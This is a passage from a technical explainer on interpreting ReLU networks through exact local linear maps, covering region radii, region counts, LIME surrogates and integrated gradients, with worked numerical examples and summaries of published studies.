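| Focus: share of the explanation that falls on the right class in a mosaic of images (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.75 |

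The gradient's poor infidelity score is consistent with the affine map being exact, because the map is guaranteed to hold only for changes too small to flip gates. The gain in sensitivity comes partly from softening the gates, which makes them change gradually instead of abruptly. Some procedures gained less than others. On ResNet-50, SmoothGrad, which already averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, scored slightly lower on two measures of faithfulness with pullbacks than with gradients.

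Satkiewicz and colleagues changed photographs in a few small steps along the softened slope for a chosen class, recomputing the slope at each step. Ten steps toward "ostrich" produced recognizable necks, eyes and beaks in photographs that contained no ostrich, while the same procedure with gradients mostly produced noise. The resulting pictures show which changes the softened slope points toward, but they are weaker evidence about why the network classified the original photographs as it did, because those features weren't in them.

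The Random Logit check compares the explanations for two classes, and a score near zero means that they differ. With the step-by-step procedure on ResNet-50, the score was 0.002 for gradients and 0.212 for pullbacks. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that pullbacks score higher because classes share visual features, but the higher score could also mean that pullback explanations are less specific to the class. They left this check out of the 60 comparisons.

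The method's own developers ran the tests, which cover only image classifiers, and they count the visual quality of the pictures as an important part of the evidence. The method uses one softening strength for all ReLUs and doesn't model the biases' contributions explicitly. The softened slope therefore has no matching offset, so it can suggest directions in which to change an input but can't reproduce the network's output.

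## Measuring how far from the input the map holds

The exact affine map at an input is guaranteed to hold until a gate flips. Until then, every hidden unit's pre-activation is an affine function of the input, so we can calculate the distance to the nearest flip.

### The distance to the nearest boundary

Let ∇z be the gradient of a unit's pre-activation z with respect to the input. The shortest path to z = 0 is along ∇z if z is negative and against it if z is positive. Moving the input a distance d along this path changes z by d‖∇z‖, so the unit's boundary is |z| / ‖∇z‖ away.

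The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the forward pass and keep every hidden unit's pre-activation.
2. Compute the slope of each pre-activation with respect to the input. These slopes are the rows of the matrices M(k) in the layer-by-layer recursion.
3. Divide the absolute pre-activation by the length of the slope. Skip units whose slope is zero, because they can't switch inside the region.
4. Take the smallest quotient. It is the radius of the largest ball around the input that fits inside the region.

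Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, prove this result and call the radius a margin. For the example network at (2, 1), the calculation gives:

| Unit | Pre-activation | Slope | Length of slope | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | 2 | (1, 1) | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| Layer 1, second | 1 | (1, −1) | 1.414 | 0.707 |
| Layer 2, first | 3 | (1, 3) | 3.162 | 0.949 |
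| Layer 2, second | −1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.5 |

The map f = x1 + 3x2 − 1.5 is therefore guaranteed to hold within a distance of 0.5 from (2, 1). A unit's pre-activation alone is a poor guide to the distance to its boundary. The first unit of layer 2 has the largest pre-activation, but its boundary is closer than that of the first unit of layer 1.

One of the region's four inequalities, x1 + x2 > 1, is redundant, but including it doesn't change the radius. A redundant inequality holds throughout the region, so its line can't cut into the ball, and its quotient can't be smaller than the radius. The closest point on that line to (2, 1) is (1, 0), and an input moving there crosses the line x1 + 3x2 = 2 first. Using a later layer's formula where it is no longer valid doesn't change the radius either, because the input has to cross a nearer boundary to get there, and that boundary already limits the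 radius.

The radius can underestimate how far the map holds, because some units can switch without changing the output. At (0.2, 0.3) the second unit of layer 1 is only 0.07 from switching, but the output is 0.5 on both sides of that boundary. The map there holds out to a distance of 0.35.

It is also a worst case over all directions. From (2, 1), x1 can rise by only 0.5 but can fall by 1. To check one particular change, you can run the changed input through the network and compare activation patterns, without using the slopes. If the patterns match, the map is exact at both inputs and everywhere on the line between them, because the region is convex.

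### Choosing a distance and paying for it

Euclidean distance doesn't suit every question. If every feature may change by up to some amount ε, the distance to a boundary is |z| divided by the sum of the absolute values in the slope of z. If the total of the absolute changes is limited, the distance is |z| divided by the largest absolute value in that slope. In the example, all three distances are 0.5 because the nearest boundary depends on x1 alone, but with hundreds of features they can differ widely. For tabular data, the distance also depends on the units, since a distance of 1 could be a year of age or a dollar of income, so the features need a sensible common scale first.

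Computing the slopes, one for each hidden unit, takes the most computation, and a separate backward pass for every unit is slow. Lee and colleagues instead hold the gates at their current values, which makes the whole network affine. They then run it on an input of all zeros and on one input per feature, with that feature set to 1 and the rest to 0. Subtracting a unit's pre-activation for the zero input from its pre-activation for a feature's input gives the unit's derivative with respect to that feature. With D features this takes D + 1 forward passes, which can run in parallel. When they needed the slopes at every training step for images of handwritten digits, a step took 0.31 seconds with backward passes and 0.027 seconds with their method.

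A digit image of 784 pixels needs 785 passes. A color photograph of 299 × 299 pixels needs 268,204, which Lee and colleagues considered too demanding without a cluster of graphics processors. Max-pooling adds more boundaries to check. For each pooling group, the formula applies to the difference between the largest value and each of the others.

### How close the boundaries are

Typical networks have far fewer regions than the exponential number that depth makes possible, so their boundaries are much farther apart than that number would imply. Along a straight line through input space, a unit switches each time its pre-activation crosses zero. With random weights, a pre-activation rarely rises and falls many times along the line, so each unit adds roughly the same number of crossings, whichever layer it is in.

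In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved two results about randomly initialized networks. The average number of regions that a line segment crosses is proportional to the number of units times the segment's length. The average distance from a random point to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of units.

They have no proof for trained networks, so they trained fully connected networks on MNIST digits to between 95% and 98% accuracy and measured them. Lines through the origin and a training image crossed about as many regions as the network had units, and the count changed little during 20 passes through the data. The average distance to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. For three layers of 64 units (n = 192), that would be between about 0.002 and 0.008. Individual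 distances within one network varied by many orders of magnitude, so the average is a poor estimate for any particular input.

A network can have a modest number of regions along a line and still have a huge number overall. Hanin and Rolnick expected the number of regions in a plane to be about the square of the number of units, and they found around 40,000 for the network with three layers of 64 units. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives their later bound for the whole input space, in which the number of units is raised to the power of the number of input features.

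Lee and colleagues calculated the radius for 10,000 test digits in an ordinary fully connected network with 98% accuracy. The median Euclidean radius was 0.0006, and no two images shared a region. The median was 0.0053 for the version of the radius that limits the total change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one gray level is 1/255, or 0.0039, so for the median image you can change any single pixel by one gray level and keep the exact map. But if all 784 pixels change, the Euclidean radius only guarantees the map for changes of up to about 0.00002 each, far less than one gray level.

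The type of layer also affects the number of regions. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes the exact regions in a two-dimensional slice of the input space, working layer by layer as AffineLens does. On the same slices, convolutional networks had many more regions than fully connected ones with slightly more parameters: 8,814 against 318 for MNIST, and 28,222 against 1,364 for Fashion-MNIST. A convolution applies one set of weights at many positions, and each position adds a boundary.

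A slice is good for comparing networks but not for finding a radius. The nearest boundary usually lies in a direction outside the slice, so distances measured within it are too large.

### Regions with a single training example

For a bank or an insurer, it may matter more how many past cases fall in the same region as the current one. Sudjianto and colleagues counted the regions that contain a single training row or, in classification, only rows of a single class:

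| Data | Hidden layers | Training rows | Regions with training rows | Single row or single class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two concentric circles | 4 of 40 units | 1,600 | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston house prices | 2 of 20 units | about 400 | 155 | 52.9% |
| FICO credit data | 4 of 40 units | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 98.2% |
| Home lending | 2 of 5 units | 6,568 | 62 | 23% |

The largest region of the home-lending network holds 2,303 loans. In the FICO network, almost every applicant has their own map, so two similar applicants can get different explanations.

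Sudjianto and colleagues call the local models in these small regions unreliable and regard such regions as a sign of overfitting. The comparison with an ordinary regression on one row is only partly fair, because the coefficients in a small region come from weights that the whole training set shaped. But the region contains no other training row that could be used to check whether those coefficients describe people like this applicant. The row count also doesn't measure the region's size, since a large region can contain only one row if the data there are sparse.

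### Where the map is no longer exact but still close

The radius tells us how far from the input the map is sure to be exact, but it doesn't measure how far the map remains a good approximation, because it depends on where units switch and not on how much the switch changes the output.

If the second unit of layer 2 in the example had an output weight of −0.02 instead of −2, the region around (2, 1), its map and its radius of 0.5 would all stay the same. But the map's error at (3, 1) would fall from 2 to 0.02.

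More generally, let w be the slope at x, and let δ be the change to the input. The error of the map at x + δ is

f(x + δ) − [f(x) + w·δ] = the average of (∇f − w)·δ along the line from x to x + δ.

In the example, δ is (1, 0). The slope equals w for the first half of the line and differs from it by (−4, 0) for the second half, so the average difference along δ is −2. Crossing even a thousand boundaries adds little error if the slopes beyond them are close to w, or if the differences cancel or are at right angles to δ.

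This suggests a test:

1. Choose the kind of change that matters, such as a plausible range of incomes or a certain type of image noise, and the largest error in the logit that you can accept.
2. Draw many changed inputs of a given size, and compare the network's logit with the map's prediction for each.
3. Increase the size until more than, say, 5% of the errors exceed the limit.

When the limit is 0.1 and only x1 increases, the original example passes up to 0.525 and the altered one up to 3. The test needs only forward passes, so it also works for inputs too large for the radius calculation. Unlike the radius, it gives no guarantee, because the sample can miss a direction in which the map fails badly. If the explanation consists of the slopes, they need to be compared separately at the changed inputs, because slopes can differ a lot while the output error stays small.

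Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) measured something similar on larger networks in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* They added up the gap, along the segment between two inputs, between the network's output and a straight line joining its values at the two ends. From (2, 1) to (3, 1) in the example, this *absolute deviation* is 0.5. It measures how much the output bends along the segment rather than the error of one input's map, but it is small when the maps along the segment nearly agree.

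They trained versions of the image network ResNet18 with different widths on CIFAR10, after corrupting 20% of the labels. The density of regions rose steadily with width, but absolute deviation rose at first and then fell in the widest networks, roughly following the test error.

Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) gives a similar contrast. Gamba and colleagues found less deviation in networks trained with it, while Humayun and colleagues found that it produced more regions around test images in VGG11, with a smaller difference in the larger VGG16. The comparison is loose because the networks and data sets differ, but it is another reason not to use a region count to measure how quickly the map fails.

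### On the way to an adversarial example

The approximation is much less accurate in some directions that people care about. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes the network misclassify it. The fast gradient sign method makes one by shifting every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this works because networks are nearly linear around real images.

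Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found every linear piece on the line between an image and its adversarial version. The two images were in different regions, and the line between them crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the median ratio of the two counts was 1.36, although the ratio was 0.99 or less for a quarter of the lines.

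The pieces could still have had nearly the same gradient, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece, weighting the pieces by length. The average difference was more than 250%. The same kind of calculation on the example's line from (2, 1) to (3, 1) gives about 63%, because the gradient changes by 126% of its length and the change applies to half the line.

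A change of 250% means that the gradient at the original image poorly describes the slopes even a short distance away in this direction. The percentage doesn't directly give the error in the logit, because much of the change may be at right angles to the line. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that their results falsify the linear explanation. The results are strong evidence against near-linearity, but the gradient's signs were still good enough to find changes to the image that altered the network's decision.

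Maps can also differ in how well they work on a whole data set. Sudjianto and colleagues applied maps from individual regions to all the training rows. For the concentric circles, the maps of the five largest regions had areas under the ROC curve (AUCs) between 0.74 and 0.92 in their own regions but about 0.50 overall, which is no better than chance. In home lending, the largest region's map had an overall AUC of 0.834, close to the full network's 0.848, so one linear model ranked borrowers almost as well as the network. However, AUC compares rankings with actual defaults, so it doesn't show that the map reproduces the network's logits.

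### Training for larger regions

Since the radius is a quotient, training can enlarge it by making slopes shorter or pre-activations larger. Lee and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss for each hidden unit:

‖∇z‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |z|).

The first term shrinks the slope, and the second pushes the pre-activation at least 1 away from zero. They average over many or all of the units because the smallest quotient involves only the nearest unit, which gives a large network very little to learn from. On the 10,000 test digits, the results were:

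| Training | Accuracy | Regions containing test images | Median radius | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0091 |
| With penalty, C = 0.25 | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0092 | 0.1070 |
| With penalty, C = 1 | 97% | 8,523 | 0.0297 | 0.4345 |

The median radius grew about fifteenfold with no loss of accuracy at this precision, and about fiftyfold with a loss of one percentage point. Nearly every image still had its own region. In the 97% network, some regions contained similar-looking digits of different classes, such as a 1 and a 7, so the same map scored both.

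The gain was much smaller on photographs. Lee and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on Caltech-256, a set of pictures in 256 categories, estimating the slope part of the penalty from a random sample of pixels. Finding the radius required too much computation, so they measured how much the gradient changed at nearby images. The median of the average change fell from 777 to 732, or about 6%, while accuracy stayed at about 81%. A penalty that works well on small digit networks may therefore do little to stabilize explanations in larger ones.

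In their experiments, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained against adversarial examples had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in the input. They leave open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust, robustness reduces the number of pieces, or something else causes both.

Regions also change during ordinary training. Hanin and Rolnick saw them expand early and then contract. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) follows training for longer and counts the boundaries that cross a small neighborhood of each point, a measure it calls *local complexity*. In fully connected networks on MNIST, local complexity rose around the training images and later fell as boundaries moved toward the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The drop was sharper in deeper networks and came sooner with more training data. *On the Local Complexity of Linear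 Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) notes that this drop coincides with greater adversarial robustness, and relates a measure of local region density to how much the network's output varies over the input space.

If the same migration happens in a credit model, the map would hold over a shorter distance for borderline applicants than for clear-cut ones. Borderline applicants are also the most likely to ask what they could have changed.

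### Larger and newer networks

Most of these results come from small networks. The exact radii are for small fully connected and recurrent networks, and the networks in Sudjianto and colleagues' table have at most 160 hidden units. The largest network with exact region counts is VGG16, a 2014 design with 138 million parameters. Humayun and colleagues replaced a max-pooling layer in it with average pooling, and SplineCam then took about seven minutes to find 1,000 of its regions in a two-dimensional slice. Balestriero and colleagues leave slices with more dimensions to future work.

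None of these studies measures a recent large model, and extrapolating to one would be risky. The rule that distance shrinks in proportion to the number of units comes from a theorem about random weights and tests on small digit classifiers. A model with smooth activation functions has no exact regions, but the sampling test can estimate how far its local linear approximation stays accurate.

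## Choosing between the exact map and a sampled surrogate such as LIME

When the changes you care about are too large for the exact map, you can query the network at many changed versions of the input and fit a simple model, called a *surrogate*, to its outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known method for building surrogates.

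### How LIME works

LIME first describes the input by parts that a person can recognize. In a text these are words, and in a photograph they are *superpixels*, patches of similar neighboring pixels. It then takes four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input by removing random sets of parts. For an image, removing a superpixel means graying it out.
2. Run each copy through the network and record the output, usually the probability of one class.
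3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from a list of 1s and 0s showing which parts are present. The fit minimizes the weighted squared error and uses at most K parts. LIME selects these with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes many coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients by least squares.

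The coefficients are the explanation. A positive one means that, on average over the altered copies, the part's presence raises the output.

The exact map gives the slope at the input, while a surrogate gives an average trend over a neighborhood. The user sets that neighborhood by choosing how to alter the input and how fast the sample weights fall with distance from it.

### One input, three neighborhoods

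The difference is easiest to see with a surrogate that varies feature values instead of removing features. In the example network, such a surrogate could vary x1 around 2 while holding x2 at 1. The exact slope in x1 is then 1 from x1 = 1 to 2.5, and −3 above 2.5.

Suppose you sample x1 uniformly from 1.5 to 2.5. Every sample lies on the line f = x1 + 1.5, so least squares returns a slope of 1, the same as the exact map.

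Now sample from 1 to 3. With t = x1 − 2, the output is

f = 3.5 + t − 4·max(0, t − 0.5).

Since t averages zero, the least-squares slope is the average of t·f divided by the average of t². The average of t² between −1 and 1 is 1/3. In the average of t·f, the terms 3.5 + t contribute 1/3. The last term matters only between t = 0.5 and t = 1, where it contributes

−½ ∫ 4t(t − 0.5) dt = −5/24.

The slope is (1/3 − 5/24) / (1/3) = 0.375, and the fitted line is f ≈ 0.375x1 + 2.5.

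Sampling from 0 to 4 gives a slope of about −0.11, so widening the neighborhood can reverse its sign. Each of the three slopes is correct for its range.

The line fitted between 1 and 3 gives 3.25 at the input instead of the correct value, 3.5. But its root-mean-square error over the whole range is 0.375, compared with 0.58 for the exact map.

LIME's usual version, which removes features, gives different numbers again. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, there are only four possible copies of (2, 1). The output is 3.5 with both features present and 0.5 for the other three copies. If each removal multiplies a copy's weight by w, the fitted coefficients for x1 and x2 are both 3/(1 + w). They are equal, although the exact slopes are 1 and 3, because removing either feature has the same effect on the output. They range from 1.5 when all copies have equal weight (w = 1) to nearly 3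 when distant copies have almost no weight (w near 0).

### OpenBox and LIME on the same images

Chu and colleagues compared LIME with OpenBox, their method for computing exact maps, on the two clothing tasks. LIME was too slow to explain all the test images within 24 hours, so they sampled 600 of the 6,000 in each task.

OpenBox's predicted probabilities matched the network's on every image. LIME's differed somewhat for ankle boots and bags, and greatly for coats and pullovers. Some of LIME's predictions fell outside the range from 0 to 1, because a linear model fitted to probabilities can output any value.

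OpenBox's map is the network's own formula rewritten, so it had to win this comparison. The result therefore doesn't test whether the explanations are useful. You can also easily prevent the impossible probabilities by fitting the surrogate to the log-odds and converting its predictions back to probabilities.

Next, they measured consistency by comparing the explanation for each image with the explanation for its nearest neighbor. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two explanations point in the same direction. With OpenBox it was 1 for about half the images, and LIME's similarities were much lower.

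OpenBox's consistency also follows partly from its construction. The images reached few regions of these small networks, so neighbors often shared a region and therefore an explanation. OpenBox would have no such advantage in the ordinary digit network that Lee and colleagues measured, where every test image had its own region. A method that gave every image the same explanation would also score perfectly on consistency, even if the explanation were inaccurate.

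The third test comes closer to measuring usefulness. Chu and colleagues set each method's few top-ranked pixels to zero and ran the altered image through the network. If a ranking is better, zeroing its top pixels should change the prediction more. On both tasks, zeroing OpenBox's pixels changed the probability more on average and changed the predicted class of more images.

But this test used the networks trained with sparse, non-negative weights, which were almost linear classifiers over the data. One region held 7,988 of the 8,000 training images in the boots-and-bags network, and one held 7,874 in the coats-and-pullovers network. It is much easier to get good results from an exact map when a single map covers nearly all the data.

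LIME's disadvantage was larger for boots and bags, where most probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Chu and colleagues explain that such probabilities barely respond to small changes in the input, so LIME had little variation to fit. This problem is separate from sampling, and fitting log-odds instead of probabilities would probably have reduced it.

### A surrogate as an average of exact slopes

One kind of surrogate has a precise connection with exact maps. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) compares a version of LIME called C-LIME (continuous LIME) with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to the input, weights all samples equally and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares.

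With the same Gaussian noise, a LIME-style least-squares fit and an average of the network's gradients have the same expected result. The slope of the fit is the covariance between the noisy input a and the output f(a), divided by the variance of the noise. By Stein's lemma, a standard result about normal distributions, this ratio equals the average gradient.

In a piecewise-linear network, the gradient at each sample is the exact slope of the region where the sample lands. C-LIME therefore estimates an average of these slopes, weighted by how often samples fall in each region. In the example, with x2 fixed at 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.5 on x1, both methods give about 0.39.

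The equality depends on the noise being Gaussian. For uniform samples from 1 to 3, the average gradient is 0.75 · 1 + 0.25 · (−3) = 0, but least squares gives 0.375 because it gives more weight to slopes near the middle of the range. The stretch beyond 2.5 is a quarter of the range but gets only about 16% of the weight.

Averaging also smooths out the exact slope's jumps at boundaries. Agarwal and colleagues prove that moving the input a distance r changes the expected C-LIME or SmoothGrad explanation by at most r times the largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A wider neighborhood therefore makes the explanation steadier but less specific to the input.

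On three data sets with between 2 and 15 features, C-LIME and SmoothGrad nearly agreed after about 100 samples. SmoothGrad stabilized after fewer samples, so anyone who has the network's weights can get an average trend with less computation by averaging gradients than by fitting a surrogate. The networks tested were small and used a smooth activation function, although the theorem also covers ReLU networks.

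### What LIME's own coefficients measure

The public version of LIME for tabular data divides each continuous feature's range into bins, by default four with equal shares of the training data. It then replaces the feature with a 1 if a sample falls in the same bin as the input and a 0 otherwise. A condition such as "your income is between 40,000 and 55,000" is easier to read than a slope, but its coefficient compares samples inside the bin with samples outside it rather than measuring a rate of change.

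Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived these coefficients for a linear model, where the right answer is known. They used Gaussian samples and a slightly simplified version of LIME. Each coefficient is the model's slope for the feature times a factor that depends on the bins, the input and the bandwidth (the width of the weighting). A feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

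The factor can distort the comparison between features, though. For the function 10x1 − 10x2, with eight further features that had no effect, a bandwidth of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, even though x1 and x2 matter equally. With a bandwidth of 0.53, x2 disappeared from the explanation.

This happens because the factor is the average feature value inside the input's bin minus the average outside it, with samples weighted by proximity. Changing the bandwidth moves the weighted center of the samples. When the center reaches the middle of the bin, the two averages are equal and the coefficient is zero. If the center moves past the middle, the coefficient changes sign. A bin's coefficient therefore compares that bin with the rest of the neighborhood, and its sign can differ from the slope's.

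Garreau and von Luxburg also found that the surrogate's prediction at the input is generally wrong, even when the model is linear and no matter how many samples are used. The exact map of a linear model has no error anywhere.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) analyzes the default software and shows that the explanation depends only on which bins the input falls in. LIME therefore has its own regions, which are boxes formed by these bins. The explanation stays the same while the input remains in one box and can change completely when it crosses into another. The training data's quartiles determine the edges of the boxes, so an edge may be far from any point where the model's behavior changes.

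### No best explanation for every neighborhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat all these methods as versions of one procedure, which they call *local function approximation*. The user chooses a neighborhood of the input, a class of simple models and a measure of error. The explanation is the simple model with the smallest average error over the neighborhood. Eight common methods fit this description with a linear model, including these:

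| Method | Inputs in the neighborhood | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the exact slope) | Gaussian noise, shrinking to zero | The network's gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise of fixed size | The network's gradient |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise of fixed size | The network's output |
| Gradient × input | The input multiplied by a factor close to 1 | The network's gradient |
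| LIME | Copies with some features set to zero | The network's output |

Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Even if a linear explanation is accurate in one neighborhood, its worst error in some other neighborhood is at least as large as the worst error of the best single linear model for the whole input space. So if a network isn't close to linear, no linear explanation of it is accurate everywhere.

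The theorem may matter little in practice, because the second neighborhood can be far from any input you care about. Once you have specified a neighborhood and a measure of error, one of these methods can be better than another.

For continuous features, Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the weights of a linear model, as gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do. LIME with features set to zero instead returns each feature's contribution, which is its weight multiplied by its value. For 3x1 − 2x2 at (2, 1), it gives 6 and −2, whereas the slopes are 3 and −2.

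They also tested the methods on a network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics. When the test set features to zero, LIME and gradient × input did better than gradients and SmoothGrad. When it added Gaussian noise, the order reversed, so the ranking depended largely on the choice of test. OpenBox's result with pixels set to zero goes against this pattern, probably because its networks were nearly linear and LIME had to fit saturated probabilities.

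*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more broadly that a single local explanation provides no tangible information about a complex model unless the developer also asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. An exact map can provide some of this information because the region's inequalities define where the map holds, but if the region is tiny, the guarantee covers very little of the input space.

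### The case for each method

The exact map is the better choice for studying how the network behaves very close to the input. It has no sampling error, and everyone who computes it gets the same answer. It also takes much less computation, because LIME needs a forward pass for every altered copy of the input, and Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 to 15,000 copies. On 2016 hardware, they needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the image network Inception, although explaining a random forest's prediction took under three seconds.

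Two runs of LIME can also disagree because they use different randomly perturbed copies of the input. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but not more accurate. *GLIME* (2023) gives a number of samples that is enough for the coefficients to settle, but this number grows exponentially with the number of features. With 20 superpixels, one factor in the formula is about 10²⁴. LIME may need far fewer samples in practice, so it's better to repeat the run with different seeds and compare the coefficients than to rely on the formula.

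LIME's main advantage is that it works with any model, including random forests and systems that combine several programs. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) cites versions for graphs, time series and survival models. Computing an exact map usually requires the network's weights, but Cong and colleagues recovered exact maps of piecewise-linear models from queries alone. Their method needs precise probabilities, while LIME can work with rounded ones.

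LIME can also explain an output in terms of things people recognize, such as superpixels in an image. The sum of gradient × input over a superpixel doesn't reliably predict what happens when you gray it out, because a change that large can flip many gates. LIME measures the effects of such changes directly.

Ribeiro and colleagues found some evidence that LIME's explanations help people. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which all the wolves, and none of the huskies, had snow behind them. They then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study compared LIME only with no explanation, so it doesn't show that LIME works better than a picture of the slopes.

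In another study, people without machine-learning training used explanations to choose between two text classifiers. The classifier with the higher test accuracy, 94%, relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and scored only 57% on new web pages. Most people correctly chose the other classifier, both with LIME and with a simpler method that removes the most influential words one at a time, but they did better with LIME.

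LIME has limits that more samples can't remove. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that superpixels can't explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, because the tone covers the whole image. If the model is highly nonlinear within the neighborhood, no linear surrogate will describe it well. They suggest estimating and reporting the surrogate's accuracy on the samples. Han and colleagues add that the implementations they know of don't hold back samples for this check, so a surrogate can overfit a small sample and look more accurate than it is.

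### Choosing by the size of the change

The choice depends on which changes to the input matter and how large they are:

- For one specific change, run the changed input through the network. You don't need a linear model.
- For small changes to feature values, use the exact map, after comparing activation patterns or running the sampling test.
- For larger changes to feature values, draw samples that represent them, and average the gradients or fit a surrogate. Check the surrogate's predictions on new samples.
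- For removing words or parts of an image, use LIME, and repeat it to see whether the coefficients are stable.

Computing both the exact slope and a surrogate is often useful. In the altered example, with an output weight of −0.02 instead of −2, the surrogate's slope over the range from 1 to 3 is 0.994, so close to the exact slope of 1 that the choice hardly matters. In the original network, the exact slope is 1 and the surrogate's is 0.375, and the difference indicates that the output bends somewhere in the range.

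A surrogate isn't always a good solution to that problem. The line fitted between 1 and 3 accounts for only a quarter of the variance in f, so reporting both exact slopes and the point where the slope changes is more informative. For an increase in x1 from 2 to 3, even the surrogate gets the direction wrong, predicting a rise of 0.375 when the output falls by 1.

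## Adding up the linear pieces between a baseline and the input

A single slope can't describe an output that first rises and then falls. *Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, takes account of every slope on the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. The score of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x_i′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt,

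which is the feature's total change multiplied by its average slope along the line. The scores divide up the difference f(x) − f(x′) rather than the output itself.

Adding up the linear pieces can explain a change in output even when the gradient at the input is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of that interval and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 in x attributes the whole rise of 1 to x.

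### From an integral to a finite sum

A ReLU network's logit has a constant gradient in each region, so the integral becomes a sum. Let P_0, P_1, …, P_n be the points that divide the line into pieces, with P_0 = x′ and P_n = x, and let g(r) be the gradient between P_(r−1) and P_r. Then

IG_i = Σ_r g_i(r) × (the change in x_i from P_(r−1) to P_r).

The output is affine within each piece, so the terms for all the features add up to the change in the output across that piece. These changes add up to f(x) − f(x′), so integrated gradients satisfies completeness without assigning scores to the biases.

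In the example, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) has breakpoints at 1/3 and 0.4 of the way:

| Part of the line | Gradient | Change in x1 and x2 | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | (0, 0) | 0.667, 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 0.4 | (0, 0) | 0.133, 0.067 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 1 | (1, 3) | 1.2, 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The scores sum to 3, which is 3.5 − 0.5. Gradient × input gives 2 and 3, as if the gradient at (2, 1) applied all the way from the origin. Both methods give scores in the same ratio here, but only because a single piece has a nonzero gradient. If the network had no biases, the two methods would give identical scores.

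With (3, 1) as the baseline, only x1 changes. The slope in x1 is −3 for the first half of the line and 1 for the second, and x1 falls by 0.5 in each half. So x1 receives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which matches the rise in the output from 2.5 to 3.5. Gradient × input still gives 2 and 3, since it doesn't use a baseline. Multiplying the slope at (2, 1) by the change in x1 gives −1, which has the wrong sign.

The sum is exact only for logits, because a probability's gradient varies within each piece. With two classes, you can correct for this by multiplying each piece's scores by the ratio of the change in probability to the change in log-odds across that piece. If f in the example is the log-odds, the probability rises from 0.622 to 0.971 along the line from (0, 0), and the scores become about 0.14 and 0.21. With more classes, each piece generally needs numerical integration, but the integrand is smooth.

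### Finding the breakpoints

Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine algorithm finds the breakpoints one layer at a time. Along a piece where all earlier gates stay fixed, each pre-activation changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. If it is q at the start of the piece and r at the end, and these have opposite signs, it crosses zero a fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along.

On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the calculation goes as follows:

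1. The first unit of layer 1 has a pre-activation of −1 at the start and 2 at the end, so it crosses zero at 1/3. The second unit goes from 0 to 1 and adds no breakpoint inside the line.
2. The first unit of layer 2 has a pre-activation of 0 at the start, −1/3 at the first breakpoint and 3 at the end. Its crossing is therefore a tenth of the way through the remaining two-thirds, at 1/3 + 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.4.
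3. The second unit of layer 2 stays negative throughout, so it adds no breakpoint.

A layer of d units cuts each existing piece into at most d + 1 pieces, so with l ReLU layers the line has at most (d + 1)^l pieces. In the example, this bound is nine, but the line has only three pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur state the bound as O(d^l). For a fixed depth, the bound is polynomial in the width, whereas the number of possible gate patterns is exponential. They found that in practice most units never switch along a given line.

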